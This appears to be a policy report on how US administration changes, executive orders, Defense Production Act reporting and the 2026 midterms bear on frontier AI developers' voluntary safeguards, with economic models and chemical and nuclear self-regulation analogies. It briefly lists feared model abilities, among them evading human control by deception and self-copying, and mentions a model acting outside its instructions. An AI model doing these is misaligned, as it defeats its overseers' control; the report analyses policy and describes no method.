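# How changes of US administration affect AI companies' safety practices when there is no federal AI safety law

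## Federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026 and the safeguards at stake

The world's most advanced AI models come largely from American companies, and the United States has no general law on their safety. Since 2023 the federal government has instead tried to influence these companies through presidential orders, signed promises, testing agreements, conditions on exports and contracts, and informal pressure. A president can change most of these alone. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety on the first day of his second term, without a vote in Congress.

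How a change of president affects AI safety depends on why companies take precautions. Companies may drop precautions they took only to satisfy the federal government, but those they take for their own reasons can continue.

### Frontier developers and their safeguards

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. The boundary of this group is less clear, and the two administrations have defined it differently. Biden's order of October 2023 covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, a measure of computing power, until the Commerce Department set its own test (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Under Trump's order of June 2026, the National Security Agency is to decide which models qualify,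 using classified tests of their skill in cyber operations (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The 2023 order's definition of a risky model gives a fair idea of what officials feared. They had three abilities in mind: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to reduce harm from a model. These are the main ones:

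- Testing before release. Developers set "red teams" on a model, people who attack it as a hostile user would. A red team may try, for instance, to get from the model the help that a layman would need to make a biological weapon. Biden's order made companies report the results of tests of that kind.
- Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers inside a model that help determine its output. Whoever copies them has the model, and can then remove the protections built into it. Locked server rooms and limits on which employees can copy the files are typical measures.
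- Safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework.
- System cards. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and risks. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023.
- Access for outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, these agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.
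- Restricted release. A developer gives a new model to a few users first, or to them alone. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for most of 2019 while it released smaller ones.
- Pauses. A developer stops training a model, or delays or withdraws it, until its protections are good enough. Anthropic promised in the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models outgrew its safety measures. A government can also force a stop. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

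Outsiders can check some of these safeguards far more easily than others. They can all read a system card or compare two versions of a safety framework to see what the company removed, but few can tell how well a company guards its model weights or how many weeks its red team had. Evidence about what companies changed after an election will therefore be much better for documents than for security or the quality of testing.

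### Statutes, rules, orders and promises

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over his veto. An agency rule is a binding regulation that a federal department or commission writes under a power granted by statute. An executive order is a president's written directive to officials within the executive branch (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). It binds private companies only where an existing statute allows it. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government, and the promise itself carries no penalty for breaking it.

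| Instrument | Who must obey | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone its text covers, companies included | Agencies, prosecutors and courts, sometimes private plaintiffs | Congress, with a new statute; a court, if the statute breaches the Constitution |
| Agency rule | Everyone the rule covers, within the limits of the statute behind it | The agency and the courts | The agency, usually through a new rulemaking; Congress; a court |
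| Executive order | Federal officials; companies only by way of a statute | The president, over his own officials; agencies, where a statute lets them act on companies | The president or a successor, by signature; Congress; a court |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody in law; the company has given its word | Nobody, through the promise itself | The company, whenever it likes |

In practice, these instruments depend on one another. Biden's order gave instructions to officials, not directly to companies. Companies had to report their tests because the order told the Secretary of Commerce to demand the reports under the Defense Production Act, an older statute about supplies for national defence. Revoking the order left the statute in force but ended the instruction to use it for this purpose.

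On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, one of 78 revocations listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). What agencies had already done under Biden's order did not lapse automatically. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which told his advisers to review all of those actions. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. A president can therefore revoke an order in a day, but removing the rules and guidance that grew out of it may take months.

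### What "no federal legislation" means

The United States has at least one federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate deepfakes. But no general federal statute requires the developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous capabilities, protect its weights, publish a safety framework or let outsiders examine it before release. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described Congress as having an open choice between continuing voluntary engagement and requiring testing of certain models before release.

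Many other federal laws apply to these companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has warned that it will act against false or misleading claims about what AI products can do. A company that lied in a system card could violate that law, even though no federal statute requires it to publish one. Criminal law covers hacking and fraud whether or not the offender used an AI model, and the June 2026 order directs the Attorney General to prioritize such cases. Laws governing specific sectors also still apply, so a bank that uses a model to decide on loans has to follow fair credit rules.

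Export control is the most active of these fields. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may go to which foreign buyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. The department issued the rule under powers it already had. Export controls can also apply to models. In June 2026, Axios reported in *Trump's shadow AI policy* that Anthropic and the administration were discussing whether to lift such controls on the company's latest models.

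The government is also a customer of AI companies, so it can write privacy and security standards into its contracts. Axios reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, was considering such a rule.

These laws apply to what a developer claims, sells or ships. None of them sets a general standard for when a frontier model is safe enough to release. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would go further, including the FRONTIER Act in the House. However, on 1 December 2026, Lau and colleagues wrote that the act's Democratic co-author was still reworking the text. Several states have passed their own AI laws.

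### The main events, July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make safety promises to the Biden White House | Voluntary commitment |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Executive order |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
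| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI | Executive order |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Policy plan |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws | Executive order |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on frontier models and cybersecurity | Executive order |
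| 29 September 2026 | Trump and the heads of six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Federal task force |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections | Election |
| 3 December 2026 | The administration and the six companies set dates for the Accord's first controls | Voluntary commitment |

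The autumn entries are oddly worded because, on the day of the Accord, Trump also signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term does not reflect a finding about what any model can do.

The change of president in January 2025 changed federal AI policy. Biden had described governing AI safely as a matter of "the highest urgency", while Trump's order of 23 January set out to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". That order led to the Action Plan. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order issued that December, also cites the January order and extends the administration's case against regulation to the states. Some earlier institutions continued, including the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, which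 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

In 2026 the policy changed again, this time under the same president. The June order opens by praising "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years, then calls for voluntary arrangements to give the government early access to the most capable models. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked.

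Axios described a large change in federal policy. It reported that the administration came in promising to get out of the industry's way but ended up steering it by intervening in individual companies, with few published standards. The Congressional Research Service saw more continuity. It described an approach that was still largely voluntary, with attention moving from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, towards security against cyberattack and other outside threats. These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the Congressional Research Service was mainly describing the order's provisions, which are voluntary on paper, while Axios was describing how officials dealt with particular firms, which had less choice. The suspension that the administration required of Anthropic, which the Congressional Research Service itself mentions, is hard to reconcile with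 a purely voluntary system.

The Accord belongs to the same turn, though it is softer than the word suggests. Under it, the companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is not a law and sets up no common auditor appointed by the government. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, boiled the terms down to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced a few days later, is a coordinating body for the federal government under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*

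These policy changes complicate any simple comparison of companies before and after January 2025. The Trump White House wanted fewer constraints in the spring of 2025 but had asked for outside auditors by December 2026. A company that weakened a safeguard at the first date and one that hired an auditor at the second would therefore have acted under different policies from the same president. The models were also changing, and the June order cites their advancing capabilities as a reason for acting, so even the 2026 policy change cannot be attributed to politics alone.

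The midterms may bring further change, this time from Congress. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities could hold hearings and, in the House, pass bills, but they would be well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. A safety law in 2027 would very likely still need Trump's signature.

The Accord now has deadlines. On 3 December officials met SpaceX (which also develops AI models), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They are to coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as the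 Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco reported in *EUA*. The wording on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January.

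## Why companies keep safeguards that no law requires

Frontier developers fund red teams and security and delay releases, though no federal statute requires them to. One reason may be the background threat, which is how likely a company thinks a binding law is if it does not act voluntarily. Companies also have other reasons, most of which depend much less on who is president.

### The background threat and other motives

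Economists have studied this question mostly in pollution control, where American agencies have run voluntary programmes since 1991. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016), a working paper from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists the benefits researchers think firms get from joining. A programme may show a firm cheaper ways of working, please customers and investors who care about the environment, delay a costlier regulation, or cover up behaviour that has drawn criticism. Only the wish to delay regulation is a response to the background threat of regulation.

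Customers want AI models that do not leak their data or obey a hacker's instructions, and they may pay more for them. They have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Under existing liability laws, a company whose model contributes to an accident may have to show a court that it took reasonable care, and an insurer may want the same evidence before setting a premium. Skilled researchers can also leave for a competitor if they think their employer is reckless.

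A company may also keep safeguards to protect itself. It runs its models on its own network first, so a model that acts outside its instructions can do damage there before any customer uses it. The model's weights are also among the company's most valuable assets, and a thief could copy them. Finally, a state or European law may require a safeguard, and the company may find it cheaper to apply that safeguard everywhere than to run two versions of a model.

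Concern for reputation is harder to separate from the threat of regulation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the public often judges an industry as a whole, so a few poor performers can bring regulation on everyone. A scandal can therefore drive away a company's customers and also make a law more likely. If the company then tightens its rules, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was worried about losing customers or about regulation.

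### A model of voluntary action under threat of law

Suppose a safeguard costs a company c and brings it a benefit b through the other motives, such as customers won or lawsuits avoided. If the company refuses, there is a probability p that a mandate follows, and complying with the mandate would cost it M. Adopting the safeguard leaves the company with b − c. Refusing leaves it with an expected loss of pM. The company therefore accepts the safeguard if

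c ≤ b + pM

This is a simplified version of the model in Segerson and Miceli's working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), which they followed with a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, the company and the regulator agree on how much pollution to cut, whereas the inequality above allows only a yes or a no. They show that with a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but the company generally agrees to a larger cut when p, the probability of a law, is higher. If p is high enough, the cut can reach the best level for society, though it need not. An agreement is therefore poor evidence of a strong threat of legislation, since a company may also sign one under a weak threat and promise little.

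The inequality makes the strong assumption that acting averts the mandate. If the company's action only lowers the chance of a mandate from p to q, that reduction is worth (p − q)M to the company. If Congress will legislate regardless of what the company does, p and q are equal and the threat gives the company no reason to act early, except that preparing in advance may be cheaper.

Some invented numbers illustrate how the model works. Suppose M = 100 and c = 25. When p is 0.4, the threat is worth 40, so the company keeps the safeguard even if b is 0. If an election lowers p to 0.1, the threat is worth only 10, and the company drops the safeguard if b is 0. If b is 20, the company keeps it, because 20 + 10 = 30, which is still more than 25. The threshold is p = 0.25 when b is 0 and p = 0.05 when b is 20. If b is 25 or more, the company keeps the safeguard even when there is no prospect of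 a law.

The threat is weaker when several companies share it. Suppose six developers acting together could bring p from 0.4 to zero, but one acting alone could bring it only to 0.35. The lone company would pay 25 to avoid an expected loss of 5, so each company waits for the others. Segerson and Miceli find that this kind of free-riding can make an agreement less likely. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) reaches a slightly more hopeful result. In its model, the government threatens a whole industry with an emissions tax unless it meets a common target, and a subgroup of firms still has an incentive to take part. If frontier developers behave the same way, a few will carry most of the burden, although all face the same threat of legislation.

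Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, add that the threat of regulation can start with citizens. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, and companies can deter a campaign by restraining themselves first. The study's data support this. Firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals in response to a greater threat of regulation, which the study measures by membership of conservation groups. By the same reasoning, a president who opposes regulation can make a campaign look hopeless, and companies then need less restraint to prevent one.

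In this model, an election affects only the safeguards that cost a company somewhat more than they return, which it accepted only because the threat made up the difference. Safeguards with c below b survive any election because they return more than they cost. Those with c far above b were never adopted, because even the stronger threat did not cover the gap.

Companies probably have a business reason to secure their model weights, at least up to the level that protects their own investment. They also have a reason to do some basic testing, since they have to know what they are selling. They are more likely to stop giving outside evaluators time with a model, publishing unflattering results, or holding back a finished model while a competitor releases one. These are guesses about how much each safeguard benefits and burdens a company, and both can change quickly. For example, a delay hurts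 a company far more when a competitor is a month behind than when it is a year behind.

### Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry set up the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The main trade association required all its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, which included more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

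King and Lenox tested the programme with the toxic emissions reports that larger plants must file with the EPA. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. In the main comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that membership did not help than that it did harm.

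The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and whatever drove companies to clean up affected non-members at least as strongly as members. King and Lenox think that membership may have shielded bad companies from scrutiny by making them look like good ones. A single company could then benefit from the programme's protection without making the effort itself, which is the free-riding in the model.

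In 1991 the EPA's 33/50 programme began asking companies to cut releases and transfers of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels, by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, and they accounted for over 60% of the 1988 emissions. The EPA offered them publicity, certificates and some technical information, and it did not penalise companies that stayed out or dropped out. By the EPA's own count, the programme reached the 50% goal in 1994, but the 1988 baseline let companies take credit for cuts made before the programme began.

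Whether joining made a difference is still in dispute:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and corrected for the fact that the firms had chosen to join. They found that participation led to a significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. It lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. Public recognition and the avoided costs of liability and mandatory rules were strong incentives to join, so b and pM both seem to have mattered.
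- Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, looked at 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined. Some plants had made a commitment of their own and others had not. Emissions fell, but a plant's own commitment had no connection with the fall.
- Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, also used data on individual plants and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

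Vidovic and Khanna studied individual plants within participating companies because the publicity went to the parent company, which left each plant with almost nothing to gain from its own promise. Their negative result shows that a commitment without a reward or a threat did little, but the programme may still have affected the parent companies.

These comparisons between members and non-members cannot easily detect the effect of a possible law, because the threat applies to both groups. A study of Ohio offers better evidence of that effect. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its largest polluters to join a voluntary programme called Tox-Minus, and 44 of them did, along with nine others. Griffiths and colleagues found that an invitation led to a significant fall in air emissions whether or not the plant joined. Firms may have expected Ohio to require cuts if the voluntary ones failed. But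 the invited plants also had the most pollution to cut, so the study's statistical matching may not have removed every difference between them and other plants. Griffiths and colleagues also cite work on another federal scheme, the Strategic Goals Program, in which the threat of regulation helped to explain cuts by both participants and non-participants.

The best-known success of self-regulation had a strong regulator behind it. American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and every utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO's reports are confidential, its ratings affect a plant's insurance premium and coverage, and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown. Ho Nieh,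 chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told E&E News for its article *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO has no legal power over the utilities, as the Government Accountability Office noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), but the NRC does. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the model's terms, a utility that ignored INPO faced a p close to 1 because the law and the agency already existed.

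People who know INPO well have been wary of treating it as a substitute for government. James Ellis, its former head, wrote in slides for CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient". After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). King has since drawn a similar lesson about self-regulation in general. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, he writes that effective programmes use outside pressure groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often bring in third parties to check compliance.

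The comparison with AI has serious weaknesses. Researchers could study chemical companies because a statute made plants report their emissions in a standard form every year. No comparable data exist on the quality of red teams or the security of model weights. Emissions also happen every day, while the worst harms people fear from AI may happen once or never. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure for a similar reason, because rare events are a poor measure of a company's performance.

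The pollution programmes also supplemented binding law. A plant that ignored 33/50 still had to obey the Clean Air Act, and studies found that plants with more inspections or penalties under that act were more likely to join. An AI company that abandons a voluntary safeguard often has no federal minimum to meet. AI companies will therefore probably do less by themselves than the record of these programmes suggests, and that record is already mixed.

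Nuclear power also differs in that regulation had reduced competition between utilities, so an operator that stopped a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a competitor. A frontier developer that holds back a model may lose customers this way. But there are few frontier developers, which should make free-riding easier to spot, and they share a reputation, much as the utilities do. According to an NRC document, the utilities support INPO because they recognize that the actions of any one of them affect all the others.

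### The 2026 midterms and the chance of a federal statute

In the model so far, an election raises or lowers p in one step. The November 2026 midterms are harder to model because Democrats took the House, by at least 259 seats to 173, and the Senate, by 56 to 44, while the administration stayed the same.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The 56% may overstate concern about AI safety, because the question put AI and data centres together, and someone angry about electricity bills could say yes without any opinion on how OpenAI tests its models.

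Before the election the prospects of a safety statute were poor. On 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the Accord, opponents blocked a frontier safety bill in the Senate, which Republicans still controlled. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, has many more plans:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports from frontier developers.
- Senator Mark Warner wants a process under NIST to test and verify AI models.
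- Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would make companies keep the technical means to shut their systems down.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

Democrats have not settled who will lead this work. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Some Republicans are interested too. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen members, and one of its three chairs is a Republican.

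A company can't work out p from this alone, because a bill also has to get past the president. p is the chance that Congress passes a mandate multiplied by the chance that the mandate then becomes law. Suppose, again for illustration, that these were 0.2 and 0.5 before the election, which gives p = 0.1. If the election raises the first to 0.6 and leaves the second at 0.5, p becomes 0.3. That is above the tipping point of 0.25 in the earlier example, so the company would take up the safeguard again even with b = 0.

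But the second number, the chance that Trump accepts the bill, may fall. Democrats can now write a stricter bill, and Trump, who has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, is less likely to sign it. If that chance falls to 0.1, p is only 0.06, lower than before the election. This could happen with Trahan's bill. Politico reported that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Losing him could make the bill stricter but less likely to become law. A stricter law would also have a higher M, so the value of the threat would fall by less than p does.

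Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass one. To override a veto, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring concludes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

Congress can get around a veto by attaching a measure to a bill that the president wants, and members of both parties were trying to do this with limits on chip exports in the annual defence bill. A company also has to plan beyond Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. A safeguard that takes two years to build may be worth starting now if a law looks likely in 2029. For a company that plans that far ahead, the midterms probably raised p even if nothing passes in 2027.

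Congress can pressure companies without passing a law. After the election, Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue. A chief executive who expects to testify under oath has a reason to keep a safeguard in the months before, whether or not a statute is likely. In the model, this pressure belongs to b because the harm is to the company's reputation and does not depend on a mandate.

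The midterms are therefore an imperfect test of the background threat. If companies add safeguards in early 2027, they could be acting out of fear of a statute or hearings, or to meet the Accord's deadlines. Safeguards that go beyond the Accord and that no committee has asked about would be better evidence that companies had revised their estimate of p.

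## What a president can order without a new statute

A president can impose requirements on AI companies without a new act of Congress if an existing statute grants the power, and can do so within weeks. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 this way in 2023. Without such a statute, a president's order binds only federal officials.

### The steel seizure case

The Supreme Court set the limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that a stoppage would leave the troops in Korea short of weapons. He ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and within two months the Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress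 or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this one.

In 1947, Congress considered letting the government seize factories in labour disputes but decided against it. Two other statutes let the government take property under certain conditions. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden later used for AI. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met those conditions and called the Act's procedure too slow for the crisis.

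Judges now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Without a statute behind it, an order that stopped OpenAI from training a model would have uncertain authority at best. Truman's order failed even though the steel mills were supplying an army at war.

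If the president cites a statute, the dispute is about what the statute allows. He can also avoid that dispute by making a request instead of a demand. Trump's order of June 2026 asks developers to submit models for review but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, does not require them to obtain a license or clearance.

### Biden's use of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from anyone if he needs it to administer the Act, including for studies of what industry can supply for the national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. President Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long used it to survey defence suppliers.

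Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to use the same power on AI developers. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies working on the most capable models had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and cyber security protected them
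- how the models did in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

NIST was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23 operations instead of 10^26. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. In practice it would take longer, because clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum.

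The order required companies to describe their safeguards, but not to adopt any. A company with poor security could comply by describing its poor security, and these provisions did not require it to withhold a model that had done badly in a test. The order affected companies' behaviour indirectly, because officials who read an alarming report might press the company to do better or ask Congress for a law. This gave companies some reason to fix problems before reporting them.

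Biden needed a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to reach foreign customers of American cloud companies. The act lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency, and Biden relied on one declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. He directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful for such attacks.

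### What companies reported before the revocation

On 29 January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) claimed that agencies had used the Act "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information", especially the results of safety tests. But BIS had sent out its mandatory survey only three days earlier, so the announcement is good evidence that companies had a duty to report, but not that they had already done so.

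Better evidence came in September, when BIS published a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). BIS wrote that it had collected information through the survey and explained what companies that had completed it would have to do next, so at least some companies had answered. BIS did not name them, count them or describe their answers, and the Act forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. The number was probably small, because BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over its thresholds for models and clusters, and it thought that 10^26 operations was more than "all or virtually all models in use" had needed.

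The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January exercise a "pilot survey". Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

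BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. Shared among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time, a trivial burden for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in a summary based on a copy from mid-November 2024, and no final version followed before Trump took office. The government had only one mandatory survey and an unknown number of confidential answers. BIS's system of safety reports was still only planned at the time of the revocation, though some people describe it as a working system that the revocation ended.

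### The legal objections

Critics doubted that a law about defence supplies could support a standing duty to report on the safety of commercial software. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that the order relied on what it called a "Cold War–era law". The wording of section 705 gives the objection some support, because it allows demands for information that serve the Act's own purposes. A study of whether American factories can make enough missile parts clearly serves those purposes, but it is less clear that a chatbot's answers about viruses have anything to do with supply.

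In the draft rule, BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment were already building AI models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage. The Act also defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and help for critical infrastructure. This is a reasonable case for asking about reliability and the security of weights. The case is weaker for asking about tests on biological weapons. BIS argued that the government had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might misuse a model, but that concern is mainly about public safety.

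Opponents could also have used the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before deciding a matter of vast economic and political importance. The government's best reply would have been that the agency was deciding very little, since the rule collected information and prohibited nothing.

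No court ruled on any of this before the revocation. The one-off survey would probably have survived a legal challenge, because it closely resembled surveys that BIS had run for years. Permanent quarterly reports were more vulnerable to a challenge. An attempt to use section 705 to set safety standards would very likely have failed, because the section is about obtaining information.

### What ended on 20 January 2025

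Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, so the rule BIS had drafted to carry out Biden's order lost its purpose. The Commerce Department kept the power Obama had delegated to it to demand reports, so a later Secretary of Commerce could send AI companies another survey without a new order on AI.

In Executive Order 14179, Trump ordered a general review of agencies' earlier work. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The budget office replaced the memoranda in April 2025. Its new guidance kept some of the old structure, including agencies' chief AI officers and minimum precautions for high-impact uses.

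Other work was harder to revoke or did not depend on Biden's order in the first place:

- NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, in January 2023. That was nine months before Biden's order, and NIST was acting on a request from Congress.
- Nine agencies had finished assessments of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. A president can ignore a finished report but cannot undo it.
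- NIST describes the US AI Safety Institute as established following the 2023 order, yet the institute outlived the order. Under its new name, CAISI, its core work has stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Trump also at first left in place Biden's other main AI document, National Security Memorandum 25. Biden signed it in October 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes. It covered the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and it made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test a model before release. On 20 January 2025 Trump gave his National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind, but the AI memorandum stayed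 in place for more than 16 months.

Trump rescinded the previous memorandum on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance, on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum requires the AI systems that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials had 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it. The old guidance therefore formally ended before its replacement was ready. Both memoranda gave instructions to agencies, and the new one can bind a developer only through the developer's contracts with those agencies.

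### Frontier risk in the AI Action Plan

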